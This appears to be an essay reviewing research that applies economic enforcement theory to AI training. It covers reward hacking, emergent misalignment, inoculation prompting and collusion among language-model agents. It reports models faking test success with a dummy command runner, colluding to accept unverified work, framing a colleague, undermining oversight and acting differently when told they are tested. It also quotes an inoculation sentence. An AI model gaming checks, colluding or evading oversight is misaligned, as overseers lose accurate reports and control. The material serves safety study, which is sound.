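| Discoveries spread slowly between learners | No | Yes, unless agents share messages or memory |
| The overseer can't replay events | No | No, if someone saved them |
| The overseer knows what the learner could do | Only partly | Only partly |
| The overseer owes the learner notice | No | No, though users may have a claim |
| The overseer is separate from the firm | Usually not | Often not |

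### What a penalty does

A court can't take more than a company owns, and a company that finds the rules too harsh can leave the market. Economists study such limits with models of a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. According to *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, these models usually assume that the agent works for pay and that somebody can enforce the contract. A model in training earns no pay and can't resign, and the developer can give it a negative reward of any size at no expense. Becker's severe fines are therefore easier to impose on a model than on a firm, although the audit experiments showed that rare, heavy penalties make training noisy.

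In Becker's theory, a fine doesn't change the offender's tastes. A driver who pays a speeding fine may still enjoy driving fast, and may speed again once the cameras are gone. By contrast, a penalty in training changes the model's parameters, and therefore how it tends to act. This change can last after the penalty ends, so a developer may not have to keep auditing a finished model to keep the benefit.

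A deployed model's parameters stay fixed, so a penalty reaches it mainly as text, such as a warning or a lower score in its record. That text may or may not change the model's behaviour. The operator can also take away the model's tools or stop using it.

Announcing a rule has only a brief effect if the training reward contradicts it. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models on programming tasks they could pass by cheating. Partway through, the researchers added a stern notice to the prompt forbidding cheating but kept rewarding it. Cheating fell for a while and then rose again, and the models never mentioned the notice in the transcripts the researchers read.

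Enforcement also matters more than announcements for deployed models. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models run competing firms that each chose how much to produce of two products. The firms could collude by dividing the market, each specialising in one product. Severe collusion occurred in half the runs, and a written ban in the prompt did not reliably reduce it. A published system of warnings, fines and suspensions cut severe collusion to 5.6%. The agents in that condition were also notified of their status every round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the reminders.

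Punishment doesn't always affect models as it affects people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares the two in a game where members of a group decide how many tokens to contribute. When players could punish each other, people's contributions in the last round rose by about 12 tokens, while the AI agents' contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

Telling a model that it is being tested may reduce its misconduct more than telling it to act ethically. Golechha, Black and Bloom found this in one model in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, but they used small samples and have little confidence in the result. Even if it holds, the effect would be a poor basis for deterrence, because the operator would have to convince the model that its real work was a test.

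### Trials, copies and reruns

A company can test only a few tax schemes in the courts, whereas each of the small models that Wang and colleagues trained had about 300,000 scored attempts. With that many attempts, a model can find loopholes its overseer didn't anticipate. Both of the models that Yudelson and Ivanov studied found a cheat that worked on every task in a set designed so that no single cheat would. The models replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success.

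Most principal-agent theory has little to offer here, because it assumes that the principal knows every action the agent could take. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* reports an extensive search that found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett told its writers that economists could easily model a principal who rewards an outcome without knowing of a harmful way to achieve it. They rarely do so because the result is obvious, so the scarcity of such models is not evidence that the problem is rare.

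Loopholes also spread differently in AI training than among firms. One bank's loophole reaches other banks through advisers and departing staff. In training, every attempt comes from the same parameters, so a trick that earns reward in one attempt becomes more likely in all later attempts once the parameters are updated. A correction spreads just as quickly, an advantage bank regulators lack. Deployed copies share parameters but usually not memories, so what one copy discovers usually stays in its own conversation. It can spread if the copies can exchange messages, as agents did before the attack on Hugging Face, or if the developer trains on the record of that conversation.

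Perhaps the most useful difference is that an overseer of AI training can rerun events. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* describes a test for price collusion that no competition authority could run on real firms. The researchers copy a simulated market and force one seller to cut its price in the copy, while keeping the random draws the same. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the test forces one down to 1.63. If the other seller cuts its price in the copy but not in the original, the forced cut must have caused it.

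In this test, two trained pricing agents earned the same cartel-level profits when each played against a copy of itself, so their profits didn't reveal that they responded differently to price cuts. One matched its rival's cuts, which made large cuts unprofitable. The other ignored them, so a rival could have undercut it freely.

Outsiders have less of this power than developers do. When the researchers ran the models themselves, two copies of a market with no forced change agreed on 94–98% of calls. When they used the models through OpenAI's public interface, agreement fell to 23–45%. An outside auditor can still average over many runs, but needs more runs to detect the same effect.

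### The developer as regulator and regulated firm

Banks argued that the Federal Reserve owed them an explanation of its stress test. Developers owe no such explanation to a model in training, so they can change their tests daily without giving one. The people and companies that rely on the finished model may have a better claim to know which tests it has to pass.

A developer usually writes the tests, marks them and profits when its model passes. In Gujarat, auditors reported pollution more truthfully under a system in which the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) similarly recommends that the team training AI agents to perform well should not control the thresholds for detecting misconduct, and that outsiders should review the system periodically.

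An AI developer is a firm, with a bank account, a legal identity and managers who read the law, so the lessons from banks and factories apply to it almost unchanged, even where they don't apply to its models. If a law made release depend on a safety score, a developer would have the same reason as the German banks to prefer whichever of two defensible measurements gave the better score.

### How misconduct spreads from a single cheat

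A tax authority seldom has to consider whether a firm that learns to use a loophole will also commit unrelated crimes such as blackmail. AI developers do face a similar question, because training a model on one kind of misconduct can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code suggested that a user who was having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin.

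In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that reward hacking can have the same effect. They told models about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through invented documents added to earlier training, and then rewarded them on real programming tasks where the cheats worked. The models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and tried to undermine oversight, although nobody had rewarded any of this (summarised in Jose and Stastny, *Shallow Beliefs*, 2026).

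According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a sentence to the training prompt that permits the cheat, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", and removes it after training. The model still learns to cheat, but it shows much less of the wider misconduct.

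Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model trained without a sentence permitting the cheat generalises from doing bad things to being a bad model. Permission would prevent that generalisation, because the cheat would no longer count as bad.

A simpler explanation is that permission leaves training with less to change. In the simplest policy from the earlier example, one adjustable number, the logarithm of the odds, sets the chance of taking the shortcut. Training has to raise that number by 9.2 to move the chance from 1% to 99%, but only by 4.6 if permission has already raised the chance to 50%. This fits evidence cited in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) that prompts which bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training also tend to inoculate better. But the same evidence fits the first explanation if a model that accepts the permission is more likely to act on it.

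In either case, the extra sentence changes only how the cheat is described, not the cheat itself or its reward. Enforcement theory does not account for a change in description, because it deals with how often an offence is rewarded and by how much.

It also suggests a danger in bans that developers enforce poorly. A government may reasonably outlaw something it can only sometimes detect, but a developer that forbids cheating and then rewards the cheats it misses may teach the model to disobey. However, Yudelson and Ivanov created this conflict with their stern notice and found no wider misconduct afterwards.

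### Has inoculation held up?

Jose and Stastny reproduced both the spread of misconduct and its remedy, inoculation. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The models ended up cheating almost every time. Five runs without inoculation gave overall misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

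The two researchers also tried to inoculate a model by first training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. Its stated beliefs did not reliably predict what it would learn from later training.

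Other attempts to reproduce the results had mixed success. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four open models. The models often cheated, but their wider misconduct varied greatly between tests. One model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of questions. Inoculation did not clearly help, and models that had received inoculation prompts misbehaved most on two of the tests. The researchers ran each version of the prompt only once, on a small model, so this is weak evidence against the method.

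Yudelson and Ivanov found that cheating essentially didn't spread into other misconduct, so inoculation had almost nothing to prevent. Their models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, discovered the cheats without help and used them on new programming tasks, but scored close to zero on most tests of wider misconduct. Neither was immune to misalignment, since both became misaligned when the researchers trained them directly on examples of bad behaviour. Anthropic's models may have differed because its documents had taught them to treat reward hacking as a single trait that belongs to a malicious character. A developer can't take for granted whether cheating will spread.

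Even where inoculation works on standard tests, it may only hide some of the misconduct. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models behaved well on the usual questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training prompt. Even a sentence with the opposite meaning could trigger the misbehavior if it had a similar form. The effect was smaller, but didn't disappear, when the models learned from their own answers or from examples with written reasoning, which is closer to training by reward.

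Mixing bad examples with harmless ones has the same drawback. In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) measured a larger gap in a small Qwen model. Inoculated versions gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time by default and 48.1% of the time when the prompt asked for a malicious assistant. Prompts asking for unusual tips also raised the rate, which is more worrying because some models would comply with a request for a malicious assistant anyway.

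Newer versions of the method are designed to remove these triggers. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports a test in which ordinary inoculation left a Qwen model with a trigger rate of 43.9% and only 19.3% of a trait that the researchers wanted it to learn. Using an invented word as the inoculation cut the trigger rate to 0.1% and kept 98.5% of the trait. This version failed on a different task, so it isn't yet a general solution.

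Another approach is to inoculate only the bad examples, which requires someone to identify them. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that the model showed more of the unwanted behaviour when bad examples were mistaken for clean ones, while inoculating clean examples by mistake did comparatively little harm. A detector that raises many false alarms may therefore be good enough for inoculation, even though using it to impose penalties would do real damage.

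### Testing the tools used against cartels

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures that governments use against cartels into five groups and suggest an AI version of each.

| Measure | Example among firms | Proposed AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, bans from bidding | Negative rewards, loss of tools or access |
| Leniency | Immunity for the first firm to confess | Better rewards for the first agent to report |
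| Monitoring | Statistical checks of bids | Message logs, random audits, replayed episodes |
| Market design | Sealed bids, help for new entrants | Less communication, more varied agents |
| Governance | Independent observers, staff rotation | Separate oversight teams, human power to shut agents down |

The proposals are mostly untested, but an experiment later in 2026 tried several similar remedies on agents that were already colluding. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's work on computer code. An agent could accept its partner's work only after seeing a complete log. The log was too long to send, so the rule always required agents to reject. But each correct judgement earned 10 points, and accepting usually earned the points. Cahyono counted an episode as collusion when both agents accepted anyway.

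He saved 15 histories for each of three models at the point where collusion had formed, then continued each one under different remedies. The table shows how often both agents still accepted.

| Remedy | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
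| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty alone had no significant effect, and the audit message made a large difference in only one model. The agents had just four episodes to respond, which might also be too few for a firm. Idowu and colleagues cite a case where designers wrote a penalty into the learning rule of simple pricing algorithms, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. That penalty changed how the algorithms valued their actions, while Cahyono's penalty only added information to a fixed model's record.

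Bringing in a new competitor can break up a human cartel. Cahyono simulated a newcomer by wiping one agent's memory. Once the reward had stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, so joint collusion ended. The old agent, however, still accepted it in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. While the reward continued, collusion usually came back, and in two of the three models it returned faster than it formed between two fresh agents.

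Using a different company's model as the newcomer didn't prevent this either, and collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 such runs. Idowu and colleagues recommend variety partly because of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, in which language models couldn't sustain high prices when playing against a simpler type of learning algorithm. Two language models from different companies may be too similar for the same remedy to work. Having more sellers also helped in that paper, where prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers and 3% above it with five.

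Leniency is harder to transfer, and none of these experiments tested it. An agent can confess only if it can recognise that it is colluding. Idowu and colleagues doubt that agents always can, though some of Cahyono's agents wrote about the rule they were breaking. Agents might also take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward.

Deployed agents can escape a bad record more easily than firms can, since an operator could change a sanctioned model slightly and release it under a new name. This matters much less in training, because the penalty changes the parameters and later copies inherit the change.

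Apart from wiping memory, the most effective remedy was to fix the rule. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs, the agents read the logs and accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. A human regulator could likewise fix a requirement that nobody can meet. But the agents' collusion had been fairly mild, because they were mostly approving sound work on incomplete evidence. Fixing a rule might be less effective against agents that profit from harming someone.

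### Do trained models seek reward at all?

A more basic objection to the whole comparison with firms is that training by reward need not produce a model that seeks reward. The finished model may keep a rewarded behaviour after it stops earning reward, or miss an easy reward in an unfamiliar setting. Hadfield and Koh compare a reward to an incomplete contract and conclude that we can't be sure what a trained model is optimizing. If they are right, an overseer who works out which behaviours earn reward may still have little idea what the model will do.

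Several of these experiments support the objection. Cahyono's agents mostly kept colluding after he told them the reward had stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov reasoned that a general drive for reward would show up fairly evenly wherever a model could game its score. But their models cheated readily on tasks like those in training and did poorly on others. In a maze task, a model could find the scoring program by looking through the files. It rarely looked, but when it did, it exploited the program. Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that their models had learned a collection of tricks and only a slight preference for using them.

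Incentives predict what training selects, whatever the model wants. In Alchian's example, an observer who knows which road has petrol stations can predict which road will still have traffic, even if the travellers don't know where the stations are. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* tested this by training copies of one small model against different rivals. A model that played against itself learned a fixed markup that kept its price close to the competitive level. A model whose rival copied its last price learned to keep prices high. Against a rival that kept undercutting, some models learned to match the cuts. In each case, the behaviour fitted what was profitable against that rival.

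But the prediction covers only behaviour that the model tries. A price war would have deterred the undercutting rival and eventually paid off, yet no model learned to start one, because the models rarely tried it. When the researchers forced price wars during training, the models did learn them, but in three of four runs they used them mostly in situations similar to the forced ones. An overseer can therefore use incentives to predict which of a model's existing behaviours will become more common in training, but needs direct tests to find out in which other situations they will appear.

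Incentives also can't explain why inoculation works. Jose and Stastny's models had the same problems and the same reward with or without the extra sentence, and nearly all of them learned to cheat. An economist would have predicted the cheating by comparing payoffs, but would have had no reason to expect the models without the sentence to behave worse on everything else.
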